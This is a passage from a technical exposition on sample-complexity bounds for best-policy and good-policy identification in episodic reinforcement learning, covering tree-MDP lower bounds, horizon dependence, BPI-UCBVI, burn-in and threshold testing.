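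This algorithm rejects the right triple with probability at most 4% and accepts a wrong one with probability below 1%, so it is correct with probability at least 95% on every MDP in the family. On the reference MDP, each episode lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 0.0323 on average. It has to fall by ln 25 = 3.22, plus an overshoot of at most 0.29, so each triple takes at most 109 episodes on average, for a total below 17,400. An algorithm that must also be correct on all other MDPs may need many more.

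A smaller gap between the best policy and the rest would give a stronger bound. With a gap of 1.1ε instead of 2ε, x falls to 0.06875 and each triple takes more episodes to test. However, a randomized policy is then acceptable whenever it passes through the right triple with probability above 1/11, so a single policy can be acceptable in up to ten alternatives. This matters little with 160 triples. Replacing n − 1 by n − 10 in the sum and using the exact divergence gives a bound of about 35,500 episodes. The gap of 2ε makes the proof simpler but the bound weaker by a constant factor.

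### Other uses of the same MDPs

The family also gives a lower bound on the number of bad episodes, those with a gap above ε. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that if an algorithm plays a deterministic policy in each episode, then on some MDP it has more than

H³SA/(6912 ε²) · ln(1/δ) − 1

bad episodes with probability greater than δ. In the example this is about 420.

To see why, suppose an algorithm had at most 420 bad episodes with probability at least 95% on every MDP in the family. One could run it for 841 episodes and return the policy it played most often, counting policies that follow the same route as one. In each alternative, every route except the best has a gap of 2ε, so with at most 420 bad episodes, the best route would have a majority. This would identify a good policy in 841 episodes, which contradicts the lower bound of 843.

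Zhang and colleagues use the family in a setting where the learner chooses a state and stage to query, but a collaborator with a fixed policy chooses the action. Let p be the smallest probability with which the collaborator chooses any action. Ignoring δ, their lower bound on the number of queries is proportional to H³S/(pε²), so 1/p replaces A. They obtain it by placing the higher probability on the collaborator's rarest action in each leaf, which the learner observes about once every 1/p queries.

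In that setting the learner can query a leaf directly, without crossing the tree, yet the factor H³S remains. In the original construction, the agent can already reach any leaf with certainty, and each episode gives it one toss of a coin of its choice. It needs many episodes because there are many coins and they differ only slightly, not because the leaves are hard to reach.

*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) applies the construction to an entropic risk measure, which values a policy by an exponential average of its total reward rather than by the expected total. With different probabilities at the leaves, the lower bound still contains SAH log(1/δ), but exponential terms replace H²/ε². The way one values rewards affects how hard each triple is to test, but not the number of triples. Li and Cheung also use a tree with good and bad states, for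 the threshold problem.

### When the tree does not fit

A full tree is possible only for certain numbers of states. With two actions, the number of states in the whole MDP must be 6, 10, 18, 34 and so on. For other sizes, one could build the largest full tree that fits and make the leftover states behave exactly like the good or bad state. But with many actions, this can waste most of the states. With ten actions and 100 states available for the tree, the largest full tree has only 11 states, 10 of them leaves, because the next size up needs 111.

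Darwiche Domingues and colleagues avoid this by building a balanced tree from half the states, then lengthening its short branches. In this case, 50 states form levels of 1, 10 and 39. The 39 states on the last level are children of only four of the ten states above them, so each of the other six gets one child from the unused half. All branches then have the same length, and the tree has 45 leaves instead of 10. In general, this method gives at least (S − 3)/8 leaves, so only the constant in the theorem changes.

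A short horizon has a larger effect. In a deterministic tree, there are only A^k sequences of k actions, so they can lead to at most A^k different states. The proof allows a third of the episode for crossing the tree. With two actions and H = 30, the tree can therefore have at most ten levels, and the original theorem covers MDPs with at most 1,026 states.

For larger MDPs, the construction uses only as many states as fit and makes the rest copies of the good or bad state. This gives the relaxed theorem, which holds for S ≥ 11, A ≥ 4 and H ≥ 6, with the same limits on ε and δ:

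E[τ] ≥ c · min(S, A^(H/3−2)) · H³A/ε² · ln(1/δ),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the other quantities. The −2 in the exponent allows for the rounding in the number of levels. With four actions, the relaxed theorem counts at most 16 states when H = 12, 256 when H = 18, and 65,536 when H = 30. Beyond that limit, adding states no longer raises the bound.

Additional states can still increase the number of episodes needed, even when episodes are short. The limit comes from requiring the agent to reach every leaf by its own choices, and Dann and Brunskill use a construction without that requirement. In their MDPs, the first transition sends the agent to one of S − 3 states uniformly at random, whatever action it takes. Each of these states is a separate bandit whose actions lead to a good or bad state with slightly different probabilities.

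The agent visits each bandit in one episode out of S − 3 on average, and it must find good actions in a sizeable share of them to be within ε of optimal. The number of episodes needed therefore grows in proportion to S, even when H is only 3. This bound does not cap the number of states that count at a value of the form A^(H/3−2).

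## Where does the power of the horizon come from?

Dann and Brunskill prove a lower bound that grows as H², and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove one that grows as H³. Two of the three factors of H in the larger bound come from the scale of the rewards. The third appears only if transitions can change from stage to stage.

### The reward scale

As in the tree construction, one early transition can determine almost H units of reward. A difference of only about ε/H in its probability can therefore change the value by ε, and detecting a difference that small takes a number of episodes proportional to H²/ε².

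The power of H is no higher than two because the variance summed over an episode is at most of order H², as Dann and Brunskill prove. Call the variance of the next state's value, given the current state, the local variance. For a fixed policy, the expected sum of the local variances over an episode equals the variance of the total reward, which is at most H²/4 because the total reward lies between 0 and H. Bounding each stage separately would give H³, since an episode has H transitions and each could lead to states whose values differ by almost H. But the local variances can't all be that large in the same episode. For example, if an early transition settles the whole reward, the later ones add no variance.

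Suppose two policies have horizon H = 30. Under the first, a fresh fair coin at each stage decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1, so each local variance is 1/4 and the total is 7.5. Under the second, a single fair toss at the start decides whether the agent's total reward is 0 or 30, so the total variance is 225, all of it from one stage. Estimating the second policy's value to a given accuracy takes 30 times as many episodes as estimating the first's.

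Dann and Brunskill used this identity to obtain an upper bound on the number of bad episodes proportional to S²AH²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This bound has the same power of H as their lower bound, but one more factor of S.

### Parallel bandits, and what happens to δ

That lower bound uses S − 3 parallel bandits. In each one, a known action, the same in every bandit, leads to the good state with probability ½ + y/2. At most one other action, which the algorithm has to find, leads there with probability ½ + y, and the rest do with probability ½. The good state then gives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining H − 2 stages, so choosing a wrong action in a fraction f of the bandits lowers the expected total reward by at least f(H − 2)y/2.

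The theorem covers algorithms that return a deterministic policy:

E[τ] ≥ c₁ (H − 2)²(A − 1)(S − 3)/ε² · ln(4/(δ + c)), with c = 1/(80e⁴) ≈ 0.00023,

where c₁ is a positive constant. The odd term δ + c comes from the averaging over bandits. The proof sets y = 160e⁴ε/(H − 2), so a policy can be ε-optimal only if it is wrong in at most a fraction c of the bandits. An algorithm that succeeds with probability 1 − δ can then have an average failure probability of up to about δ + c per bandit, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis's theorem turns this into ln(4/(δ + c)). The same choice of y explains the very small range of ε. Their theorem needs y to be at most ¼, which means ε ≤ (H − 2)/(640e⁴).

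For most sizes of MDP, the c can be avoided. With fewer than 4,368 bandits, one wrong bandit is more than a fraction c of them. The algorithm must then get every bandit right at once, so its probability of failing on any given bandit is at most δ, and the factor becomes ln(4/δ).

With many more bandits, however, greater confidence takes few extra episodes on these MDPs. With a million bandits, a policy may be wrong in up to 228 of them. An algorithm that fails in each one independently with probability c/2 has about 114 failures on average, and the chance of more than 228 is below 10⁻¹⁹. It therefore needs no extra episodes to go from 99% confidence to an error probability of one in a billion. The construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues avoids this by putting the whole difference in value at a single triple of stage, leaf and action, where one mistake makes the answer wrong.

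### Transitions that change with the stage

In Dann and Brunskill's construction, the agent meets its bandit at stage 2 in every episode, so letting the transitions vary by stage would give it nothing more to learn. To get a third factor of H, the agent must be able to meet the bandits at many stages, and their success probabilities must differ from stage to stage.

Dann and colleagues stated a bound of this kind in 2017, in an appendix to their paper on PAC and regret. They claim that, for small enough ε, any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times H³SA/ε² episodes has probability at least some fixed δ₀ of failing to return an ε-optimal policy on some MDP with stage-dependent transitions. The bound has no log(1/δ) factor, although they say an existing technique would supply one. For the proof, they refer to a theorem by Jiang and colleagues (2017) about a more general class of decision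 problems, which layers hard bandits over the stages. They say the bandits should be in the first half of the episode and the rewards should come in the second half.

A simple way to build such layers is to randomize both which bandit the agent reaches and when it arrives. If arrival is equally likely at each of H/2 stages, and every state acts as a new bandit at each stage, there are about SH/2 bandits instead of S. Each bandit still requires a number of visits proportional to AH²/ε², because its reward lasts for H/2 stages. An episode visits only one bandit, so the total number of episodes is proportional to H³SA/ε².

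In the construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, the agent chooses its arrival time by staying in the waiting state. They note that their proof adapts to stage-independent transitions and gives H². The simplest way to see this is to remove the waiting state and start every episode at the root of the tree. The agent then reaches a leaf at the same stage in every episode, so only the LA pairs of leaf and action need testing, where L is the number of leaves. If the tree has d levels, the good state pays for R = H − d stages. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

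E[τ] ≥ LA · R²/(32ε²) · ln(1/δ).

There are at least S/4 leaves. If crossing the tree takes at most a third of the episode, R is at least 2H/3, and

E[τ] ≥ H²SA/(288ε²) · ln(1/δ).

This holds for ε ≤ H/12 and δ ≤ 1/16, when there are at least four pairs and the states form a full tree.

The earlier example had H = 30, eight leaves, two actions, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, and its bound was 3,835 episodes. Without the waiting state, the number of things to test falls from 160 to 16, but the good state gives reward for 26 stages instead of 16. The bound becomes 16 × 26²/32 × ln 20 ≈ 1,013. There are ten times fewer things to test, but the bound falls by a factor of less than four because each remaining test is harder.

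### Rewards that add up to at most 1

A factor of H² in these bounds comes from the reward scale and disappears when every reward is divided by H, so that an episode's total is at most 1. This rescaling changes the unit of accuracy but not the learning problem. A policy that was within ε of optimal is now within ε/H, so restating a bound in the new unit means replacing ε with Hε. H³SA/ε² then becomes HSA/ε², and H²SA/ε² becomes SA/ε².

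| Transitions | Each reward at most 1 | Total reward at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-independent | H²SA/ε² | SA/ε² |
| Stage-dependent | H³SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |

All four lower bounds also have a factor log(1/δ), and they leave out constants.

In the example, with the accuracy fixed at 1/30 of the largest possible total reward, the version without a waiting state gives lower bounds of 1,013, 1,174 and 1,260 episodes at horizons of 30, 60 and 120. These bounds never exceed 1,349, however long the episode. With the waiting state and stage-dependent transitions, the bounds are 3,835, 9,706 and 21,629, and for long horizons they roughly double whenever H doubles.

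Rewards can be normalized by requiring either that each reward is at most 1/H or only that the rewards in any episode add up to at most 1. The second requirement is weaker, and also allows an environment that gives no reward until the last stage and then gives 1. A lower bound proved under the stricter requirement also holds under the weaker one, because the hard MDPs satisfy both, but an algorithm's guarantee need not. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that the best earlier algorithms for evenly spread rewards need a number of episodes proportional to SAH²/ε², plus a term in 1/ε, when only the total is bounded. An algorithm designed for totals of up to H makes its confidence intervals H times too wide when the total never exceeds 1.

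### Is a long horizon harder in itself?

The SA/ε² in the table is also the lower bound for contextual bandits, where the agent sees a state, chooses one action, receives a reward and starts again. It's surprising that planning over a thousand steps might need no more episodes than choosing a single action. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, observed that people consider long horizons very challenging, yet known bounds depended on the horizon only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether removing them would reveal a lower bound that grows with H. Later papers describe this as a conjecture that the number of episodes must grow polynomially with H.

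A small case suggests why the answer could be no. Suppose an agent can either take a sure reward of 0.35 or try to stay in a state for H steps, earning a reward of 1 if it never slips. It slips with probability p at each step. With H = 100 and p = 0.01, it succeeds with probability 0.366, so it should try. With p = 0.011, it succeeds with probability 0.331, so it should take the sure reward. With H = 1,000, slip probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0011 give almost the same two success probabilities, but the gap between the slip probabilities is ten times smaller.

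But a longer episode also provides more trials. On the MDP with the lower slip probability, an attempt lasts about 63 steps on average when H = 100 and 632 when H = 1,000. With δ = 0.05, the change-of-measure argument gives a lower bound of 706 attempts for H = 100 and 714 for H = 1,000, so the extra data almost exactly offset the extra precision needed. This relies on p being the same at every stage, so that every step provides data about the same probability.

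The general answer came in several steps, all for stage-independent transitions and total reward at most 1. In 2020, Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes polynomial in S, A and 1/ε and growing with the horizon only as log³H, according to Li, Wang and Yang. The algorithm uses a finite set of policies that approximates all the others, and this takes far too much computation to be practical. A year later, Zhang, Ji and Du found a computationally efficient algorithm with a bound of SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, times logarithmic factors that still included log H.

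Li, Wang and Yang removed H from the bound completely. Their algorithm collects data by running every stationary policy (one that ignores the stage). There are A^S of these, about a million for ten states and four actions, and the resulting bound is (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵. In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) replaced the exponential dependence on S with a polynomial one and obtained S⁹A³/ε², up to logarithms of quantities other than H.

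The most recent result, from July 2026, matches the lower bound in its leading term. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove that the regret over K episodes is at most √(SAK) + S⁸A³, again up to logarithms that don't involve H. Setting the average policy gap to ε, as in the earlier conversion from regret, yields a number of episodes of order

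SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε.

### Removing the last logarithm

Removing the remaining log H dependence took new ideas, because log H enters the standard analysis in more than one place. One is a sum over visits to each state-action pair. The error in an estimated transition shrinks with more visits, and the usual proof adds up 1/n over those visits, where n is the number so far. An agent that can stay in one state may visit the same pair KH times in K episodes, so the sum is about ln(KH). If H is as large as 2^K, this logarithm is on the order of K and the bound is useless.

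Zhang, Ji and Du solve this by collecting a stock of early visits to each pair. Suppose the agent visits a pair H times in each of 1,000 episodes. The whole sum is then about ln(1,000H), which is 20.7 when H is a million. Starting the sum after ten episodes, when there are already 10H visits, leaves ln(1,000H/10H) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for any H. It is difficult to collect enough visits to pairs that are hard to reach, so their algorithm splits each exploratory episode into two phases, one to reach the target state and one to gather samples from there.

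Another source of dependence on the horizon is the number of value functions. Even with stage-independent transitions, the optimal value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so the same estimated probabilities must work for H different sets of values. Requiring this for each stage separately puts a log H into the bound. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, with nonnegative rewards, a state's optimal value cannot rise as the remaining time shrinks. Suppose there are three states with values between 0 and 1, rounded down to multiples of 0.1. Each value can drop at most ten times, so there are at most 31 different sets of rounded values, even in an episode of a million steps. Simple rounding can exaggerate the variance when values are close together, so Zhou and colleagues treat values near the average separately.

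### What is settled

For stage-independent transitions with total reward at most 1, the horizon does not affect the leading term, and polynomial dependence on H is unnecessary, which answers Jiang and Agarwal's question. For stage-dependent transitions, the lower bound of HSA/ε² rules out a horizon-free algorithm, because each added stage has new probabilities to learn even when the rewards are normalized.

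The horizon-free bound is still mainly of theoretical interest because its second term is so large. With S = 10, A = 2 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and the other logarithms, SA/ε² is 200,000 episodes but S⁸A³/ε is 80 billion. The first term is larger only when ε is below 1/(S⁷A²), which is one in 40 million here. With the same values and a horizon of a million steps, the 2021 bound of Zhang, Ji and Du, which Zhou and colleagues list with a single factor of log H, is about 3 million episodes. The horizon-free bound is smaller than this one only if the horizon is a number with more than 100,000 digits.

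Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the S⁸A³ term can be reduced or removed. If it can be removed, learning in an MDP with stage-independent transitions is no harder in the worst case than learning in a contextual bandit, up to logarithmic factors. They also suggest trying to prove the opposite, for example that the extra term in the regret must be at least S^(1+α)A for some α > 0. MDPs would then be harder than contextual bandits when the number of episodes is limited.

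## Do algorithms reach the worst-case bound, and at which accuracy and confidence?

Algorithms do reach the worst-case bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* introduced BPI-UCBVI in 2020, the first identification algorithm with a guarantee of order H³SA log(1/δ)/ε², but the guarantee holds only for very small ε. Later work matched the bound for every ε, and a 2026 result removes the extra logarithms in some cases.

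### How BPI-UCBVI explores and stops

The exploration comes from UCBVI, an algorithm for keeping regret low that Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017. After every episode, UCBVI estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency. It works backwards from the last stage to compute an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come for each stage, state and action. This estimate is the sum of the immediate reward, the average optimistic estimate at the next state, and a bonus that shrinks as the visit count n grows. In the next episode the agent takes the actions with the highest estimates. If an action looks good only because the agent has rarely tried it, trying it lowers its estimate by shrinking the bonus.

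UCBVI has no rule for stopping. BPI-UCBVI adds one by computing an upper bound G on the gap of the policy it is about to play, using only the data. This takes a second backward pass:

G_h(s, a) = min{H, 6√(Vβ*/n) + 36H²β/n + (1 + 3/H) · (average of G_{h+1} at the next state)}.

V is the variance of the optimistic estimate at the next state. V and the average use the estimated transitions. When G at the start of the episode is at most ε, the algorithm stops and returns the policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, G is at least as large as the true gap after every episode, so any policy the algorithm returns has a true gap of at most ε.

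The quantities β* and β determine how cautious the bound is:

- β* = ln(3SAH/δ) + ln(8e(n + 1))
- β = ln(3SAH/δ) + S ln(8e(n + 1))

β* controls the error in a single average, the expected optimal value of the next state. β controls the error in the whole transition distribution, which has S − 1 free probabilities, and this brings in the factor S. That factor affects only the term in 1/n, which eventually becomes smaller than the term in 1/√n.

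### Solving for the number of episodes

Until the algorithm stops, G exceeds ε in every episode. Adding up over τ episodes gives an inequality for τ. With ℓ = ln(3SAH/δ), and leaving out constants and other logarithms, it is

ετ ≤ √(H³SAℓτ) + H³SA(ℓ + S).

The square root comes from the 1/√n terms. It contains H³ instead of H⁴ because the local variances in an episode add up to at most order H², as in the previous section. If the square root is the larger of the two terms, then τ ≤ 4H³SAℓ/ε². Otherwise τ ≤ 2H³SA(ℓ + S)/ε. The number of episodes is therefore at most of order

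H³SAℓ/ε² + H³SA(ℓ + S)/ε.

The first term has the form of the lower bound, with ln(3SAH/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and it dominates once ε is below about 1/S. The published theorem requires ε ≤ 1/S² because its proof solves the inequality less tightly, which leaves a term in 1/ε^(3/2). In the earlier tree example, with S = 18, A = 2 and H = 30, these thresholds are 0.056 and 0.003, while values can be as high as 30.

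The upper and lower bounds match only in their growth rates. No visit count can exceed τ, so the 36H²β/n terms alone keep G above ε until τ reaches 36H³β/ε. For the example with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 410 million episodes on every MDP of this size, even one with no randomness, compared with a lower bound of about 11,000. The proof makes little attempt to keep the constants small, and a practical version would need a much tighter G.

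### Burn-in

The burn-in is the amount of data an algorithm needs before the leading term of its guarantee dominates. For UCBVI, the regret over K episodes is at most √(H³SAK) + H³S²A, up to logarithmic factors, and the first term is larger only when K exceeds H³S³A. This threshold corresponds to ε = 1/S, where H³SA/ε² equals H³S³A.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the burn-in of earlier algorithms. The table lists the burn-in of four of them, without constants or logarithms, and its value for the example.

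| Algorithm | Burn-in (episodes) | In the example | Leading term dominates for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 315 million | 0.056 |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁵ | 875 million | 0.033 |
| MVP (2021) | S³AH | 350,000 | 1.7 |

All four have the same leading term, so a comparison that looks only at the limit of small ε would rank them equal.

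The burn-in was hard to remove because the agent estimates the transitions and the values from the same data. The two sets of errors are therefore dependent, and standard concentration inequalities do not apply directly. Earlier proofs for algorithms that estimate the transitions dealt with this by controlling the whole transition model, which has on the order of S²AH parameters, so they needed far more than S data points. Zhang and colleagues found a way to separate the dependence without this cost. They prove that a modified version of MVP has regret at most of order

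min{√(H³SAK ln⁵(SAHK/δ)), HK}

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every K. For identification, this gives H³SA/ε² episodes up to logarithms, for every ε up to H. Even a learner with a generative model needs as many transitions in the worst case, so having to explore by playing whole episodes does not change the order.

In the example with δ = 0.05 and a million episodes, however, the fifth power of the logarithm multiplies the square root by about 2,800. The smaller of the two terms is then HK, which holds even for an algorithm that learns nothing. If the unstated constant is 1, the guarantee improves on HK only after about 54 billion episodes.

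### Removing the logarithms

*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) traces one of these logarithms to the exploration bonus. A standard bonus is proportional to √(V ln(K/δ)/n). To bound the expected regret, one sets δ to about 1/K, because a failed estimate can add up to HK to the regret. With a million episodes, the logarithm is then 27.6, however often the agent has visited the state.

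Zamir and colleagues' algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, divides by the visit count inside the logarithm in its bonus, as the older bandit algorithm MOSS does. The logarithm falls to 1 as visits accumulate, which makes the bonuses smaller, so the estimates can drop below the true optimal values. The usual proof no longer works because it requires the estimates to stay above those values. They instead bound how far below the estimates can fall and how the shortfall carries over from each stage to the one before it.

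The 2026 result is an expected regret of order √(H³SAK), with no logarithm, once K is large enough. A corollary gives the first identification algorithm to match H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² up to a constant, in some regimes. Because the condition on K is again a burn-in, this result removes the extra logarithms only for part of the range of ε, whereas the 2023 result covers every ε with those logarithms.

### From low regret to one good policy

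Several of these guarantees are for regret, and turning them into guarantees for identification takes some care. The simplest conversion, as described earlier, returns a random one of the K policies that a low-regret algorithm played. If the expected regret is at most C√(H³SAK) for some constant C, Markov's inequality gives

P(gap > ε) ≤ (C/ε) · √(H³SA/K).

For this to be at most δ, K must be at least C²H³SA/(ε²δ²). Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies this minimum by 10,000, but multiplies the log(1/δ) factor in the lower bound by only about 2.5.

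A more careful analysis could not remove the polynomial factor in 1/δ entirely. Suppose an algorithm plays m bad policies while searching and only good ones afterwards. A policy drawn at random from the K episodes is then bad with probability m/K, so K must be at least m/δ to keep that probability at most δ. On most of the hard MDPs, m is at least 1 because the agent chooses its first policy before seeing any data. The second factor of 1/δ arises because a regret bound of order √K allows the number of bad episodes to keep growing with K.

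It would be better to return an average of the K policies, because its gap would be exactly the average gap and Markov's inequality would be unnecessary. But averaging the action probabilities in each state does not produce that policy. Suppose one policy goes left and then takes action 1, while another goes right but would take action 2 on the left. An agent that uses each policy equally often goes left and takes action 1 in half of all episodes, but an agent that averages their action probabilities does so in only a quarter. The correct average weights each policy by how often that policy reaches the state, which the agent cannot compute without knowing the transition probabilities.

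The repeat-and-test conversion in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* avoids the problem. Suppose each run yields a policy with a gap of at most ε/2 with probability at least one half. With M = log₂(2/δ) independent runs, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − δ/2. Testing each policy on

N = (8H²/ε²) · ln(4M/δ)

fresh episodes puts all the averages within ε/4 of the true values, again with probability at least 1 − δ/2, by Hoeffding's inequality. The policy with the best average is then within ε of optimal. For H = 30 and ε = 1, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises M from 6 to 12 and the total number of test episodes from about 267,000 to 991,000. The tests add a term in log²(1/δ), but it has no factor SA and only H² in place of H³, so it matters only for extremely small δ. Applied to the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, this conversion gives the right dependence on both ε and δ, up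 to logarithms.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use the same tree MDPs to prove a worst-case lower bound on regret. For every algorithm and every T ≥ HSA, there is an MDP on which the expected regret over T episodes is at least √(H³SAT)/(48√6).

### Counting bad episodes

The H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² bound on bad episodes for PAC-MDP algorithms came from another conversion, which returns the route played most often. This conversion loses only a factor of two and no power of 1/δ, but it works only because each alternative MDP has a single good route. In an MDP with thousands of ε-optimal policies, the algorithm could play a different one in each good episode and repeat one bad policy, and the conversion would then return the bad policy.

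The UBEV algorithm of Dann et al. (2017) comes within a factor of H of the lower bound on bad episodes. For ε below 1/(S²A), it has at most order H⁴SA/ε² bad episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee is Uniform-PAC, which means that with probability 1 − δ it holds for all ε at once, so the algorithm converges to optimal play.

### What confidence costs

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.95% increases ln(1/δ) in the lower bound from 3.0 to 7.6. The same number of extra episodes could instead reduce ε from 1 to 0.63.

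In BPI-UCBVI's guarantee, raising the confidence increases the number of episodes by an even smaller proportion. When δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 in the example, the factor ln(3SAH/δ) rises only from 11.1 to 15.7, because most of it comes from requiring the confidence intervals to hold for all 1,080 combinations of stage, state and action at once. This factor is 3.7 times ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.05 and 2.1 times at δ = 0.0005, and it is at most twice ln(1/δ) when δ is below 1/(3SAH), about 0.0003 here. The upper and lower bounds are therefore closest when both ε and δ are small. Kone and Jamieson describe tight guarantees at moderate confidence as an open problem, because existing algorithms have large secondary terms, some of them polynomial in log(1/δ).

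### A fixed number of episodes

All the identification algorithms so far are meant to run until they can guarantee their answer. A user may instead have a fixed number of episodes and want the best policy they can get from them. Stopping BPI-UCBVI early would give such a user little assurance. In the example, G stays at its maximum of 30 for at least the first 11 million episodes, so during that time it gives no information about the policy's quality.

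*Instance-Dependent Fixed-Budget Pure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Jun, 2026) studies the fixed-budget version of the problem, in which the algorithm receives a budget of B episodes but no ε or δ, and must return a policy at the end. The paper bounds the probability that the returned policy's value is more than ε below optimal, for all ε above a threshold that falls as B grows.

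Their algorithm, BREA, works backwards from the last stage. At each stage it spends half of its budget finding out how easily the agent can reach each state, and the other half comparing actions there and eliminating the worse ones. The agent follows the policy already chosen for later stages when it tests an action. Let W(s) be the largest probability with which any policy reaches state s at a given stage, and let Δ(s, a) be the loss from taking action a there instead of the best one (for a unique best action, its lead over the second best). Up to constants and logarithms, the failure probability is at most

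exp(−εB/c) + exp(−B/(H⁵D)),

where c is polynomial in S, A and H, and D is the largest value over the stages of

C² · Σ_s (1/W(s)) · Σ_a 1/max(Δ(s, a), ε/W(s))².

C lies between 1 and S, and is larger when the agent has less control over which states it reaches. States where one action is clearly better add little to D, so the failure probability falls faster on easy MDPs.

Kim and colleagues argue that learning with a fixed budget can also need fewer samples because the algorithm does not have to certify its answer. They note that fixed-budget bandit algorithms benefit when many arms are good, and can give useful guarantees even with fewer pulls than arms.

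The tree example shows how many fewer episodes can be enough. Suppose 80 of its 160 triples are good and lead to the good state with probability 0.625, the other 80 are bad and lead there with probability 0.5, and ε = 1. An agent can pick five triples at random, play each 200 times and return the most successful. All five are bad with probability about 3%, and a bad triple rarely beats a good one over 200 plays, so 1,000 episodes give a good policy with probability above 95%. A PAC algorithm with δ = 0.05 must also rule out that some triple has probability 0.75, because all the others would then be unacceptable. The change-of-measure argument shows that ruling this out takes at least 6,000 episodes on average.

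In the worst case, however, a fixed budget saves nothing beyond constants. An algorithm that always stops after B episodes and fails with probability at most δ on every MDP is an (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm, so the lower bound applies to it. Solving that bound for δ shows that, for ε up to H/24, every fixed-budget algorithm has a failure probability of at least

min{1/16, exp(−3456 ε²B/(H³SA))}

on some MDP. In the same terms, BREA's main exponent is never worse than order ε²B/(H⁵C²SA), because D is at most C²SA/ε². C is 2 in the tree MDPs, so there BREA's guarantee requires about H² times as many episodes as the lower bound.

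## What does it cost to certify that no policy reaches a threshold?

Every algorithm in the previous section ends by returning a policy, even when all the available policies are poor. Many users instead want to know whether any policy meets a benchmark. A hospital may ask whether any new treatment protocol does at least as well as the standard one, and a cloud provider may ask whether any routing rule meets its service agreement. It is useful to learn that no policy does, but the agent needs evidence to conclude this.

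Li and Cheung formalize this task as good-policy identification. The agent knows the states, actions, horizon, rewards and a threshold μ0, but not the transition probabilities or the distribution of the first state. It must stop and return either a deterministic policy or the answer None. If V* is above μ0, the MDP is a positive instance, and any policy with value at least μ0 is correct. If V* is below μ0, the MDP is a negative instance, and only None is correct. An algorithm is δ-PAC if it stops and returns a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ on every positive and negative instance.

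The three-state example shows how a single run of an ε-optimal identification algorithm can fail at this task. Take μ0 = 0.95 and ε = 0.08. With p₁ = 0.5, the late policy's gap is 0.1, so the algorithm has to return the early policy, which reaches the threshold. With p₁ = 0.48, the early policy is worth 0.96 and still reaches the threshold, but the late policy's gap is only 0.06, so the algorithm may return the late policy, which is worth 0.9 and misses the threshold. A safe ε is at most V* − μ0, which the agent doesn't know. On a negative instance no ε works, because the algorithm always returns a policy.

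### When V* equals the threshold

The definition leaves out MDPs with V* = μ0, on which every δ-PAC algorithm takes an infinite expected number of episodes. This result, which Li and Cheung attribute to Degenne and Koolen's *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (2019), can be shown by a change of measure.

In the three-state example with μ0 = 1.0, p₁ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, suppose that an algorithm tries "go" at stage 1 only 10,000 times on average. If p₁ were 0.501, the instance would be positive, and the algorithm could answer None with probability at most 5%. If p₁ were 0.499, the instance would be negative, and the probability of None would have to be at least 95%. Each trial adds only 0.000002 to the divergence between p₁ = 0.5 and either neighbor, so 10,000 trials add up to 0.02. By the data-processing inequality, the probability of None at p₁ = 0.5 must then be both below 10%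 and above 90%, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any finite average number of trials, using closer neighbors for larger averages, such as 0.5001 and 0.4999 for a million trials.

Without a tolerance, the number of episodes needed is finite when V* is away from the threshold but grows without limit as V* approaches it. A tolerance removes this problem. Degenne and Koolen list a bandit version in which both answers count as correct whenever the extreme mean is within ε of the threshold. On negative instances, let g = μ0 − V* be the distance to the threshold.

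### Ruling out arms

In a bandit, certifying None means showing that every arm is below the threshold. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study the mirror image, where the question is whether every arm is above it. In both versions, the expected number of pulls is at least

kl(δ, 1 − δ) · Σ_a 1/d(μ_a, μ0),

where d(μ_a, μ0) is the KL divergence from arm a's reward distribution to one of the same type with mean μ0. The sum arises because moving arm a alone across the threshold makes None wrong, and only pulls of arm a can reveal that change.

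Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, so that 1/d = 2/(μ0 − μ_a)². Nine arms have mean 0 and one has mean 0.4. Each of the nine contributes 8 to the sum and the last contributes 200, for a total of 272. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs at least 272 × 2.65 ≈ 721 pulls. The formula also gives the best way to divide the pulls, with nearly three quarters going to the arm at 0.4. Each arm's contribution depends on its distance from the threshold, whereas in best-arm identification it depends on the distance from the best arm.

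Always pulling the arm with the highest upper confidence bound matches this bound, including its exact constant, as δ goes to zero. For any fixed δ, the algorithm in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) comes within logarithmic factors of the bound.

### A tree of gambles

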